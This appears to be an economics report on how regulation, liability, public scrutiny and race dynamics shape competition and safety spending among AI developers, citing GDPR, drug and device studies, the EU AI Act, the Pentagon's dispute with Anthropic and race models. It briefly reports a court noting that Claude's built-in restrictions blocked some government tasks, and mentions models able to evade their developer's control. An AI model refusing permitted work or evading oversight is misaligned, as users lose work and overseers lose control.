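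Neither study had an ideal comparison group, since a website anywhere in the world must follow the GDPR if it targets people in the EU. Peukert and colleagues checked online piracy sites, which already operate in a legal grey area and had little reason to obey the law. These sites did not significantly change their use of suppliers, which makes it more likely that the law caused the drop at other sites, though the researchers avoid a firm causal claim. They also found that the use of outside suppliers' cookies, small files that can identify a visitor, stayed lower for the rest of the six months, as the law intended.

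Large suppliers may have gained for reasons other than small suppliers' higher compliance costs. A website can share liability for its supplier's violations, so it has reason to drop any supplier it doesn't trust. A website cutting suppliers may also keep the most useful ones. Johnson and colleagues ruled out another popular explanation, that consumers consent more readily to famous companies. Concentration rose whether or not a website asked its visitors for consent, so the websites' own choices must have caused the rise.

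Google's gains came in advertising and visitor measurement, where suppliers handle a lot of personal data. This fits a fear of liability better than a general preference for Google. Under either explanation, a small supplier could lose customers even if it complied fully and at low cost.

### Apps and investment after the GDPR

The effect on mobile apps was much larger. Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between July 2016 and October 2019. When GDPR took effect, more than a third of available apps disappeared and the entry rate of new apps fell by 47.2%. Developers had been adding about 200,000 apps a quarter in 2016 and 2017, so a 47.2% fall from that rate would mean about 94,000 fewer each quarter.

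Janßen and colleagues explain the two effects with a simple model. A developer has to guess an app's revenue before building it, and goes ahead if the guess is higher than the cost of development. The GDPR raised that cost and reduced what developers could earn from users' data, so fewer projects looked worthwhile. The developer of an existing app already knows its revenue and only has to decide whether it justifies the cost of compliance. The apps that exit are therefore ones that earn little, but the apps that are never built include some that would have become popular.

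The data fit this account. According to NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*, a summary of the study, the number of new apps that became successful fell by more than 40%, almost as much as entry overall. If developers could have predicted which apps would succeed, they would have cancelled mostly the ones that would fail.

In a survey of 650 German app developers in October 2019, 85% named administrative burdens as a challenge of the GDPR, and 48% named additional costs. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one. The respondents were all still in business, so their answers may understate the effect.

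The study's main weakness is that it has no unaffected group of apps for comparison. The law applied to developers anywhere who handled EU residents' data, so the estimates depend largely on comparing the store before and after May 2018 and could include the effects of other changes at that time. Janßen and colleagues also estimate that consumers' benefit from apps would fall by 32% in the long run. That figure comes from a model in which the lower rate of entry continues, but their data end only 17 months after the law took effect.

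The study counts apps, so a large company's neglected side project has the same weight as a start-up's only product. It is strong evidence that fewer products reached the market, but it doesn't show that large developers took customers from small ones.

Investment fell for some young companies as well. NBER's *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025) summarises research by Jia, Jin, Leccese and Wagman on 97,717 investment deals from 2014 to 2019. They compared deals in 24 EU countries with deals in the United States. After May 2018, the monthly number of EU deals led by American investors fell by 21% relative to US deals, and the amount invested fell by 13%. They found no statistically significant fall in EU deals by European investors.

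New ventures that had never raised money lost more funding than those that had, and companies that worked with data lost the most. Investors know less about a new company, so an unfamiliar law adds more uncertainty. Many American investors began to join deals alongside Europeans who knew the local rules, and the law's effect on funding weakened over time. The comparison with the United States improves on a simple before-and-after study, but American investors were also doing more deals at home during this period, which may explain some of the 21% gap.

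### Medicines and medical devices

Drug regulation gives clearer evidence that a costly rule can help the largest firms. American law requires a company to prove in trials that a new medicine is safe and effective before selling it, and most of the cost of those trials is fixed.

Thomas (1990), in *Regulation and Firm Size*, studied how US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rules affected drug companies with large and small research budgets. A fall in the number of new American drugs could have other causes, such as a shortage of promising ideas, so Thomas compared American research productivity trends with British ones. He reasoned that British companies faced the same scientific difficulties without the FDA's rules.

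Smaller American companies suffered "devastating reductions in research productivity" because of the rules. The largest ones apparently benefited, because their sales rose as competition weakened. The theory of raising rivals' costs predicts this pattern, in which a rule raises a firm's own costs but the firm still profits from it. The comparison depends on British and American companies having otherwise similar trends.

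The FDA has loosened its rules for some medical devices. It sorts devices into three classes, with the lightest review for class I and the strictest for class III, and has sometimes moved an established type of device to a lower class while leaving others where they were. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) compared the types that moved with those that didn't and found that looser rules increased both market entry and innovation, especially among smaller and less experienced firms. The prices of procedures that use the devices also fell.

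Fiedler, in *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"*, cites Rogers's finding that after device types moved from class III to the less strictly regulated class II, companies introduced 2.3 more new devices a year per device type, from a base of 0.5. New entrants accounted for roughly 30% of the increase, or about 0.7 devices a year, and established companies accounted for the rest. Moves from class II to class I had a smaller and less certain effect on patents, which suggests that loosening an already moderate rule brings less entry.

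Rogers found no increase in severe harm to patients. Severe events declined for mature technologies and where companies faced more liability. But the FDA presumably loosened the rules for devices that it had reason to consider safe, so the result is a poor guide to what would happen if it stopped reviewing a new and poorly understood device.

### Banks and polluting plants

After the financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 and related rules greatly increased compliance work at American banks. Trebbi and colleagues quote JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, who told shareholders that the bank would add 13,000 employees for regulation, compliance and control between 2012 and 2014. That number alone doesn't show whether the burden was heavier for JPMorgan, relative to its size, than for small banks.

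Some bank rules weigh more heavily on small banks, and others on large ones. A community bank needs someone who understands the lending rules even if it makes few loans. But regulators demand more capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses, as a bank passes certain asset thresholds or becomes more important to the financial system. In the payroll data, the compliance share in finance is highest at mid-sized firms, as it is in the wider economy. Those data average the years before and after 2010, so they can't isolate the effect of Dodd-Frank.

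The effect of regulation on entry is also hard to isolate. Few new banks opened in the United States in the years after 2010, but interest rates near zero also made it harder for a new bank to profit from lending out its deposits. Attributing the whole decline to regulation would require ruling out the effect of low rates.

Environmental rules often treat new plants more strictly than old ones, which protects firms established before the rule, whatever their size. List and others (2003), cited by Trebbi and colleagues, found that air-quality regulation greatly reduced the formation of new plants in New York State between 1980 and 1990.

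The rule and how officials enforce it determine whether small plants bear a heavier burden than large ones. Pollution equipment can cost less per unit of output at a large plant, and small plants may be quicker to inspect. But regulators may exempt small polluters or concentrate inspections on large ones. The peak in payroll costs at mid-sized businesses is less pronounced in manufacturing and utilities than in finance or retail.

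Payroll data also capture less of the compliance cost in these industries. In surveys that Trebbi and colleagues cite, labour accounted for 93.9% of compliance costs in finance but only 68.4% in manufacturing, where firms must also buy equipment and build structures. A payroll study of AI developers would similarly miss the cost of the computing power they use for tests and filters.

### What has happened since the EU AI Act

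The EU proposed its AI Act in April 2021 but has postponed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2027. Most research so far therefore measures how people reacted to the proposal, before companies had to comply.

Investors seem to have expected some companies to gain from the EU's AI Act. *Jurisdictional Capital and AI Regulation* (2026), an International Monetary Fund working paper, finds that companies with both a deeper EU presence and faster AI hiring had higher stock returns when the European Commission proposed the act in April 2021. The effect was stronger for companies with high-risk AI or earlier compliance experience. Differences in size, foreign exposure or lobbying did not explain the effect.

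That is an advantage for incumbents, but it comes from familiarity with European regulation, so a medium-sized German firm could have it over a much larger newcomer to Europe. Share prices also reflect only what investors expected in 2021, before the proposal included duties for general-purpose models. Start-ups have no publicly traded shares, so an event study can't measure their losses.

*Diagnosing the impact of the EU AI Act on market access* (Graham and Nur Akcan, 2026) compared device approvals, patent filings and venture funding for AI in healthcare before and after the Act's announcement, over six years in total. It found no sustained, statistically significant change, except that averages for EU and non-EU countries differed in data from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Healthcare may react less than other sectors because medical device makers already expect long reviews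 and heavy documentation.

Surveys of small companies are more negative. In October 2025, Semafor's *Europe's AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds* reported that a third of European developers at small technology companies had removed or downgraded features to comply with rules, while 60% had not. The App Association, an industry group that campaigns on technology rules, commissioned the survey and described Europe's approach as "regulate first, innovate later". The answers also don't separate the effects of the AI Act from those of data protection rules, and the companies named data handling as a main reason for the changes.

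Total investment figures can't settle how rules affected competition, because a few deals can distort them. *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026) shows this distortion. IT infrastructure received 65% of European AI venture capital in 2025, but 27.8% in EU members alone. Very large deals made up about 73% of the value of AI investment worldwide. One such deal can increase a country's total in a year when most of its start-ups raise less money.

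Hiring data are just as easy to misread. In the same paper, the median of an AI hiring index across 27 countries turned negative in 2021, the year the Act was proposed, and stayed negative until 2023. It then rose to 6.8 in 2024, the year the Act entered into force, and to 8.0 in 2025. The wider technology market, which slumped in 2022 and then boomed after the release of ChatGPT, is a more likely cause of both movements than the law's proposal and adoption.

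### Which lessons apply to AI developers

American frontier laws exempt small companies far more completely than the GDPR does. The payroll evidence suggests that such exemptions do reduce small firms' compliance spending, and that the burden will be heaviest for developers just above the $500 million revenue threshold. The 500-employee peak doesn't apply here, because these laws don't count staff.

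The EU AI Act is closer to the GDPR, since low revenue doesn't exempt a developer with a very capable model from its duties. Still, a third of frontier models are unlikely to disappear, as a third of apps did after the GDPR. Many apps earned so little that a few days of legal work could cost more than they brought in. For a frontier developer, compliance costs are small compared with the cost of training.

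The app study is more relevant to small companies that build products on someone else's model. Like an app developer, a two-person business selling an AI tool for screening job applicants has low revenue and uncertain prospects. If meeting the high-risk duties would cost as much as the profit it expects, it may never launch. Judging by the study of American investors, it may also struggle to raise its first money in the months after the rules begin, even if investors return later.

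Drug approval would become the closest comparison if governments began to license frontier models. A developer would have to pay for required tests and wait for permission before earning anything from the model. Thomas's results suggest that the largest developers could gain from this system, even if they paid the same testing costs as everyone else. Current state laws require far less, so their effect on competition is likely to be smaller than the drug evidence suggests.

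An exemption protects a small company less when customers' choices, rather than compliance costs, put it at a disadvantage. For example, a hospital that could be sued over an AI system it uses may choose a developer with a published safety framework and an outside auditor over a start-up that saves money because the law exempts it from both. Website suppliers lost business in much the same way when sites that were worried about their own liability dropped them.

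That effect could also be brief. After the GDPR took effect, most website suppliers recovered within months, while regulators issued no fines. Only advertising stayed more concentrated. If the EU enforces its AI rules as slowly as it enforced the GDPR, buyers may soon go back to choosing models by price and quality. Strict early enforcement would give buyers more reason to stay with large developers.

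Researchers could test this by recording which AI suppliers companies use before and after December 2027. This will be harder than it was for websites. A browser shows every outside supplier a web page contacts, but outsiders can't tell which developer's model a company's hiring tool runs on. Researchers would need purchase records or surveys, and would have to start collecting them before the deadline.

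## How scrutiny and liability can burden the largest developers more

A well-known developer attracts more scrutiny from journalists, lawyers and officials than an obscure one. If its model gives a teenager dangerous advice, the story may make the national news, while the same answer from a start-up's model may go unnoticed. The well-known developer may therefore have to make its model safer than its rivals' to protect its reputation, and lose some performance as a result. This pressure works against the advantage that large firms get from spreading fixed costs over more sales.

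### An entrant with a looser standard

In *Safety vs. Performance* (2024), Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt model this pressure with one incumbent and one entrant. Each company labels a share α of its training examples with the answers that are best for performance, and the rest with the answers that are best for safety. It then fits a linear regression, which predicts each answer as a weighted sum of the inputs.

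A company's reputation suffers if its model strays too far from the safest answers. The incumbent can stray less than the entrant before this happens, because regulation often targets the developers that use the most computing power and the public finds more failures in a model with many users. All users choose the model that performs best, so the entrant can enter the market once its model performs as well as the incumbent's.

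Suppose the incumbent has unlimited data. Its model ends up somewhere between the best-performing model and the safest one. If L measures how far apart those two are, then

safety loss = α²L

performance loss = (1 − α)²L

If the incumbent's safety loss cannot exceed 0.64L, the highest α it can choose is 0.8, which leaves a performance loss of 0.04L. More data can't reduce that loss, because the safety labels cause it.

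An entrant with no safety limit can label all its data for performance. Its only loss comes from having limited data, and with N examples this loss shrinks in proportion to N^−0.34, an exponent that earlier researchers estimated for language models. At some finite N, the loss falls below the incumbent's 0.04L, so the entrant can match an incumbent that has unlimited data. If a stricter safety limit forces the incumbent's α down to 0.7, the incumbent's performance loss rises to 0.09L, and the entrant needs only about one-eleventh as much data to match it.

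When the incumbent's data is also limited, the amount of data the entrant needs is proportional to the size of the incumbent's dataset raised to a power c. The value of c falls as the incumbent's dataset grows.

| Incumbent's dataset | c | Growth in the data the entrant needs if the incumbent's grows 16-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 1 | 16-fold |
| Medium | 0.75 | 8-fold |
| Very large | 0 | None |

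The middle row follows from 16^0.75 = 8. It describes growth within the medium range and leaves out constant factors, so it doesn't mean that an entrant always needs half as much data as the incumbent.

The incumbent falls behind in the medium range because its two sets of labels conflict. If it fits the examples too closely, the safety labels distort answers that should serve performance. It can prevent this with a penalty on large weights, but the penalty also slows learning from the performance labels. Ten times as much data cuts the incumbent's performance loss by about 44%, compared with 54% for the entrant. With a small dataset, a shortage of examples hurts the incumbent more than the conflict does, so the entrant gains nothing from its looser standard.

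The advantage shrinks if the entrant has a safety limit too. Let D be the difference between the performance losses the two companies would have with unlimited data. While D is large, the data an entrant needs to match an incumbent with unlimited data is proportional to D^−2.94, so halving D multiplies the data needed by about eight. At smaller values of D, the exponent is −3.94, and halving D multiplies it by about 15. If both companies have the same standard, D is zero and no finite amount of data is enough. A law that exempts small developers helps keep D above zero.

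The model shows that scrutiny can help an entrant, but not how much it helps one today. It assumes that safety and performance conflict, as two different targets do in a regression. Bai and colleagues found no such conflict in their larger models, and without one, the entrant gains nothing from ignoring safety. The model also measures the entrant's needs by the amount of data, although chips and money may be harder for a new developer to get.

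Jagadeesan and colleagues point out that their model covers only market entry, not whether the entrant survives. An entrant that wins many users will attract more scrutiny and may then have to accept the same loss of performance as the incumbent. They also warn that when barriers to entry are lowered this way, the entrant succeeds by being less safe.

### When every firm must meet a minimum standard

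A rule that sets the same minimum for everyone can also hurt the leader, by making its rivals' products more like its own. *Minimum Quality Standards, Fixed Costs, and Competition* (Ronnen, 1991) models an industry in which firms first choose a quality level, with higher quality costing more to develop, and then compete on price. Without regulation, the firms keep their qualities far apart, because similar products would force them to undercut each other. A minimum standard makes the low-quality firm improve. The high-quality firm also improves, to keep its product distinct, but the gap still narrows. Prices fall relative to quality, and all consumers are better off.

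A standard version of this model has two firms and no variable costs. The leader's quality is s₁, its rival's is s₂, and buyers differ in how much they would pay for each unit of quality, spread evenly from zero to a. The prices are

leader's price = 2a × s₁(s₁ − s₂)/(4s₁ − s₂)

rival's price = a × s₂(s₁ − s₂)/(4s₁ − s₂)

Both prices fall to zero if the qualities are equal. The table shows what happens when a minimum standard raises the rival's quality from 2 to 4, with *a* at $10 and the leader's quality at 10.

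| | Rival's quality is 2 | Rival's quality is 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's price | $42.11 | $33.33 |
| Rival's price | $4.21 | $6.67 |
| Rival's price per unit of quality | $2.11 | $1.67 |
| Share of potential buyers who buy | 79% | 83% |
| Leader's revenue per 100 potential buyers | $2,216 | $1,852 |
| Rival's revenue per 100 potential buyers | $111 | $185 |

The leader loses 16% of its revenue even though it already met the standard. It can recover some of that revenue by raising its own quality, but the improvement costs money, and its profit stays below the original level.

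The rival's revenue rises by two-thirds, but its costs rise too. If a quality of 2 was its most profitable choice, the improvement raises its profit only if the leader responds by moving further upmarket. Napel and Oldehaver (2009), in *A Dynamic Perspective on Minimum Quality Standards under Cournot Competition*, explain that the standard helps the weaker firm by committing it to a higher quality. The leader knows that its rival can't return to a lower quality, and adjusts its own quality in response.

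The weaker firm loses this benefit if firms compete by choosing quantities, as in the Cournot model used earlier for fixed costs. Valletti (2000), in *Minimum Quality Standards under Cournot Competition*, found that even a mild standard then reduces total welfare, and Napel and Oldehaver show that both firms' profits fall. AI has features of both kinds of competition, since developers contract for computing capacity in advance but can change their prices overnight. A moderate standard cuts the leader's profit under both kinds, but could raise or lower the rival's.

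A demanding standard can instead benefit the leader. In Napel and Oldehaver's example, the weaker firm's profit reaches zero when the minimum quality is about 2.1 times what it would have chosen without a standard, or 74% of the leader's original quality. Any higher minimum drives the weaker firm out and leaves the leader without a competitor. A safety rule modelled on the leader's practices could easily be that strict.

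These results apply to safety rules only if buyers treat safety as part of a model's quality. If they don't, a rule raises every firm's costs without making their products seem more alike to buyers.

### Firms that can't pay for the harm they cause

Under liability law, a company may have to compensate the people it harms, but it can't pay more than it owns. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. That person can lose only $30,000, so they have too little reason to be careful.

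Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $1 billion of harm, and a $1 million safeguard would halve that chance. The table compares a developer that could pay the full $1 billion with a start-up that has $20 million. Both are strictly liable, meaning they must pay for any harm they cause, however careful they were.

| | Rich developer | Start-up |
|---|---|---|
| Expected payment without the safeguard | $10 million | $200,000 |
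| Expected payment with the safeguard | $5 million | $100,000 |
| Saving from the safeguard | $5 million | $100,000 |
| Worth $1 million? | Yes | No |

For the same risk, the start-up expects to pay two cents for every dollar the rich developer expects to pay. Liability therefore works like a variable cost that is lower for firms with few assets. If their models compete for the same customers, the start-up can charge less because victims would bear most of the cost of a disaster it caused.

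The discount is smaller under a negligence rule, which makes a company pay only if it took too little care. A developer that installs the safeguard then owes nothing, whereas under strict liability it is only less likely to owe something. In this example, the safeguard is worth buying for any firm with more than $100 million under negligence and more than $200 million under strict liability. The start-up wouldn't buy it under either rule.

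AI start-ups also vary widely in how much they can lose. One that has raised $2 billion can pay substantial damages. Even if it has spent the money, its investors could lose a company they value highly to a large judgment. The liability discount is greatest for small firms with little money and little to sell, which are unlikely to train the most dangerous models.

### Lawsuits and insurance

Victims and their lawyers also have more reason to sue a rich company. If a case costs $2 million to bring and the defendant has only $1 million, suing for damages loses money even if the claim succeeds. OpenAI has enough money to be worth suing. Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that eight state attorneys general sued the company in October 2026, after Florida sued in June. They allege that it presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was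 not. OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private suits over alleged harms. The company says it has built strong protections for different age groups.

These suits alone do not show that liability burdens leading developers more. If two chatbots were equally safe and one had 100 times as many users, it would be involved in about 100 times as many harmful conversations. Liability burdens the leader more only if the leader pays more per user, and showing that would require data on claims and payments for developers of different sizes. A large company can also spread the cost of its legal team over more sales. State attorneys general can ask a court to order product changes as well as payment, so having few assets protects a small developer less against them than against plaintiffs who seek only money.

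Insurance could make small firms bear more of the cost, but they have little reason to buy it. In Shavell's example, 70% of the premium for full coverage would go toward losses the person would not have to pay without insurance. For the start-up with $20 million, the share would be 98%.

Lawmakers could make insurance compulsory. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) finds that this can give firms a proper reason to be careful if insurers can see their precautions, but can make firms less careful if insurers can't. It can also exclude firms that can't afford the premium, even if their work is worth more than the harm it risks. For the start-up, a fair premium for $1 billion of cover would be $10 million, or half of everything it owns. The $1 million safeguard would cut the premium to $5 million, so the start-up would want to buy it, but the insurance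 rule might still keep the start-up out of the market. A minimum-asset rule has the same drawback. Either measure would remove the small firm's discount but could create a barrier to entry.

Developers may not be able to insure fully against the worst cases. According to Nolan, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" could cover a catastrophic AI incident. A disaster costing trillions of dollars would exceed what any developer could pay, so even the largest firms have too little financial reason to prevent it. A firm's wealth matters most for harms costing millions or billions, which a leading developer can pay for but a start-up can't.

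### The Pentagon's case against Anthropic

Because governments depend on a leading developer's products, they can impose burdens on it that no start-up would face. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare.

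The Pentagon later asked for a contract that allowed all lawful uses. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two, arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth banned defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. The Pentagon also declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might spy on or sabotage government systems.

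The Pentagon relied on two different laws, so Anthropic brought two cases, which have had opposite results so far. In August, the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for criticising the government's views on AI. The judge noted that the government had conceded Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Days before the ban, Hegseth had threatened to declare Anthropic essential to national security and force it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

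In September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that the majority found the Pentagon had acted because of a contract term it considered essential, not because of the company's support for AI regulation. The majority also noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from completing tasks for government users. The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and barring its use in Defense Department work, as Huamani (2026) explains in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*.

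Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, which was still open in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

The agreement itself was worth $100 million a year, about 0.3% of Anthropic's revenue at its average rate for the first half of 2026. But Anthropic gave the appeals court evidence that the wider measures could make it lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. The court refused in April to suspend the designation, and described the danger as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company".

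Actual losses were probably well below the highest forecasts. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that on March 27, a month after the ban began, the California judge blocked the government from carrying it out. Anthropic's revenue then more than doubled in the second quarter, though it might have grown faster without the dispute. The company warns investors that, whatever the courts decide, customers may delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts.

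### The price of safety and the price of a quarrel

Only part of this loss is a cost of safety. A customer that wants a product without restrictions may buy from someone else, and Anthropic accepted that risk when it kept its terms. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The California court made a similar distinction, finding that the Pentagon could choose its supplier but could not impose such broad penalties.

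| Loss | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Pentagon contracts that require all lawful uses | Anthropic's safety terms |
| Other defence work that the designation rules out | Disputed: the courts disagree about the Pentagon's motive |
| Sales to civilian agencies, and to contractors for non-military work | The political dispute |

Anthropic's safety terms caused more of the loss if the appeals court is right about the motive than if the California court is. On the California court's view, a company with the same terms but better relations with the government might have lost only the Pentagon's business.

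The dispute also shows that a burden on one leading developer does not necessarily help small firms. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns. But Anthropic had needed 18 months of vetting to get its top-secret clearance. A start-up would have to go through a similar process before taking over classified work, so established suppliers were the most likely to gain.

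Another government action that year affected only the most capable models. Lawfare's article on the government's unofficial licensing system reports that on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned 19 days later, on July 1. At its average rate for the first half of the year, Anthropic would earn about $1.7 billion from all its products in that time. It could have lost only a fraction of that, because customers could still use its older models.

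This loss is harder to classify. The government was in court with Anthropic at the time, so the dispute may have played a part. But OpenAI also initially limited its release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, which suggests that officials were worried about powerful models in general. If so, the lost sales resemble the cost of a safety delay, and they fell on the leaders because only the leaders had such models. A developer several months behind could keep selling, though it might face the same treatment once its models became as capable.

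### Open-weight models and prices

A developer that publishes its model's weights avoids some of these pressures. Anthropic could withdraw its models because it controlled access to them, but no order can recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. Buyers who run an open-weight model on their own computers don't have to let its maker store their data or check their requests. If the model causes harm, a victim may find it easier to sue the company that used it than a developer in another country, which may have no assets in the victim's country for a court to seize.

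Publishing the weights doesn't exempt a developer from the law, though. The three US state laws on frontier AI apply to large training runs whether or not the developer releases the weights, and the EU exempts open-weight developers from only some documentation requirements. Some open-weight developers are also rich, such as Amazon, which makes the open-weight model Ergo and has far more to lose in court than a start-up that sells a closed model.

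Some of the safety cost also moves to the buyer. A bank that runs the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own servers pays for more than the computing power. It must build its own filters and monitoring if it wants them, and it may have to pay any damages alone if something goes wrong.

Open-weight models limit what closed developers can charge. Any company with enough chips can offer the same open-weight model, so competition pushes its price towards the cost of running it. Suppose that price is $1 per million tokens and buyers would pay $2 more for a better closed model. The closed developer can then charge at most $3. If it spends 20 cents per million tokens on safeguards that buyers don't value, it still can't charge more, so the 20 cents comes out of its profit. If everyone who hosts the open-weight model had to add the same safeguards, the two prices could rise to $1.20 and $3.20, and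 customers would pay for the safeguards instead.

Efficient filters put the closed developer at only a small disadvantage. If it spends $1 on computing to process a million tokens, filters that add 1% to that cost reduce its profit by one cent. Wrong refusals and delayed releases can reduce its profit more, because they lower the $2 that buyers would pay for a better model.

Makers of open-weight models face lighter scrutiny, but they don't yet earn a large share of the industry's revenue, judging by Epoch AI's figures for the leading Chinese firms. Revenue understates how much people use these models, though, because anyone can run them without paying the developer. Closed developers may also have to cut prices to keep customers who could switch to an open-weight model, even if few ever do.

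## How competition changes what developers spend on safety

Competition from cheap rivals can leave a developer with less money for safety. Economists who model AI races instead study how the fear of finishing second can lead even a rich developer to cut its safety work.

Most of these models build on *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2016 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates and extends its model of a race. Each firm has a level of capability, safety precautions slow it down, and the fastest firm wins. Suppose a firm's speed equals its capability minus its spending on safety. A leader with a capability of 10 can spend almost 2 on safety and still beat a rival that has a capability of 8 and spends nothing. If the rival's capability is 9.5, the leader must spend less than 0.5 to win. Each firm is tempted to cut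 safety a little to get ahead, and each cut gives the others a reason to do the same. The pressure is weaker when firms would rather see a rival win than suffer a disaster.

### What cheaper compute does to safety

The 2016 model gives each firm a fixed capability. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, let firms buy computing power and divide it between performance, p, and safety, s:

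p = B × X_p^β

s = A × X_s^α × p^(−θ)

Here X_p and X_s are the amounts of compute a firm uses for performance and for safety. B and A measure how productive each kind of work is, and β and α measure how quickly performance and safety improve with more compute. The exponent θ measures how much harder it becomes to make a model safe as its performance rises. Finally, s is the odds that the firm avoids causing a disaster, so s = 4 means odds of 4 to 1, or a probability of 80%.

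A firm's chance of winning equals its share of the firms' total performance. In the main version of the model, any firm can cause a disaster, which cancels the prize and leaves everyone with a further loss.

If every firm multiplies both kinds of compute by c, each firm's odds of safety change by a factor of c^(α − θβ). The table shows the effect of quadrupling both when α and β are both 0.5. Two firms each start with odds of 4 to 1, so the probability that both avoid a disaster starts at 64%.

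| θ | Each firm's odds of safety | Probability that one firm avoids a disaster | Probability that both do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Rise by 41% | 85% | 72% |
| 1 | Stay the same | 80% | 64% |
| 2 | Halve | 67% | 44% |

Each firm's performance doubles in all three rows, so neither has a better chance of winning than before. At θ = 2, both firms have spent more on compute and are in more danger than before.

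This calculation assumes that firms keep dividing their compute in the same way. Jensen and colleagues also let firms change the division, and find numerically the point at which no firm wants to change its choice. For identical firms, higher compute prices make a disaster less likely only if θ is greater than α/β. Firms that pay more for compute buy less of it for both safety and performance. If danger rises steeply with performance, the lower performance prevents more harm than the lost safety work would have.

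Researchers know much less about how safety improves with compute than about how performance does. Jensen and colleagues cite experiments by Bai and colleagues in which helpful and harmless models improved at similar rates as they grew. That would suggest a low θ, at least for ordinary harmful answers. The experiments are weak evidence about models that can evade their developer's control, because the models tested were far too limited to do so.

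### Helping one firm pull ahead

Cloud companies often give favoured AI developers cheaper compute. The effect on safety depends partly on how secure a lead this gives the developer. In this model, if a firm's chance of winning is q, improving its performance by 1% raises that chance by about (1 − q)% of its current value. The increase is 0.5% at q = 50% but only 0.05% at q = 95%. A firm that is almost certain to win therefore gains little from better performance and can use its cheap compute for safety. With a large enough subsidy to one firm, the model's probability of disaster falls almost to zero.

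A small subsidy can have the opposite effect. The favoured firm buys more performance, but the race stays too close for it to relax, and its rival may also cut corners to keep up. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes an experiment in which pairs of people repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Falling behind made them more likely to choose unsafe development. This supports the idea that a firm may cut corners when it falls behind, although individuals in a simple game don't have a company's staff, lawyers or reputation to consider.

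Suppose one firm gets more performance than its rival from the same compute. If θ is high, subsidising the stronger firm is safer than subsidising the weaker one, because a longer lead relieves the pressure on the firm most likely to win. If θ is low and either firm could cause a disaster, subsidising the weaker firm is safer, because both firms are then willing to spend on safety and a wider gap would push the weaker one to spend less. In an example where the stronger firm is twice as productive and a subsidy halves the price of compute, giving no subsidy is safest when θ is very high.

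Whether subsidising the more cautious firm improves safety depends partly on why it is cautious. If it thinks safety is hard to achieve and its rival thinks it is easy, subsidising it is safer when their beliefs are far enough apart and only the winner can cause a disaster. The subsidy can backfire when their beliefs are similar. If the firm is cautious because a disaster would harm it more, subsidising its rival is often safer, because the rival would otherwise cut safety sharply to compete, while the cautious firm won't cut much even if it falls behind.

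Jensen and colleagues tested these claims on many combinations of numbers but did not prove them. Their model also has a fixed set of firms, with no entry or exit, which is a serious gap for anyone asking whether safety measures help incumbents. A subsidy large enough to make the leader safe works by leaving its rivals almost unable to compete, so it acts as a barrier to entry. The model includes the gain in safety but not the higher prices buyers might pay.

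### What happens when more firms join the race

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. In the model, each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, they put more of it into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

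When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she works, that a firm suffers if a rival causes a catastrophe, whether or not the firm itself races.

For example, suppose a firm would lose 100 in a catastrophe and gain 50 from winning the race. If it stays out, there is a 30% chance that the other firms cause a catastrophe, so it expects to lose 30. If it joins, the risk rises to 35%, but the firm has a one-in-five chance of winning if there is no catastrophe. It then expects to lose 35 and gain 6.5, a net loss of 28.5. Joining is better for the firm, although it makes the race more dangerous for everyone.

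Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It can also reduce the risk if there are only a few firms, because they spend enough of the extra resources on safety, but it raises the risk if there are many.

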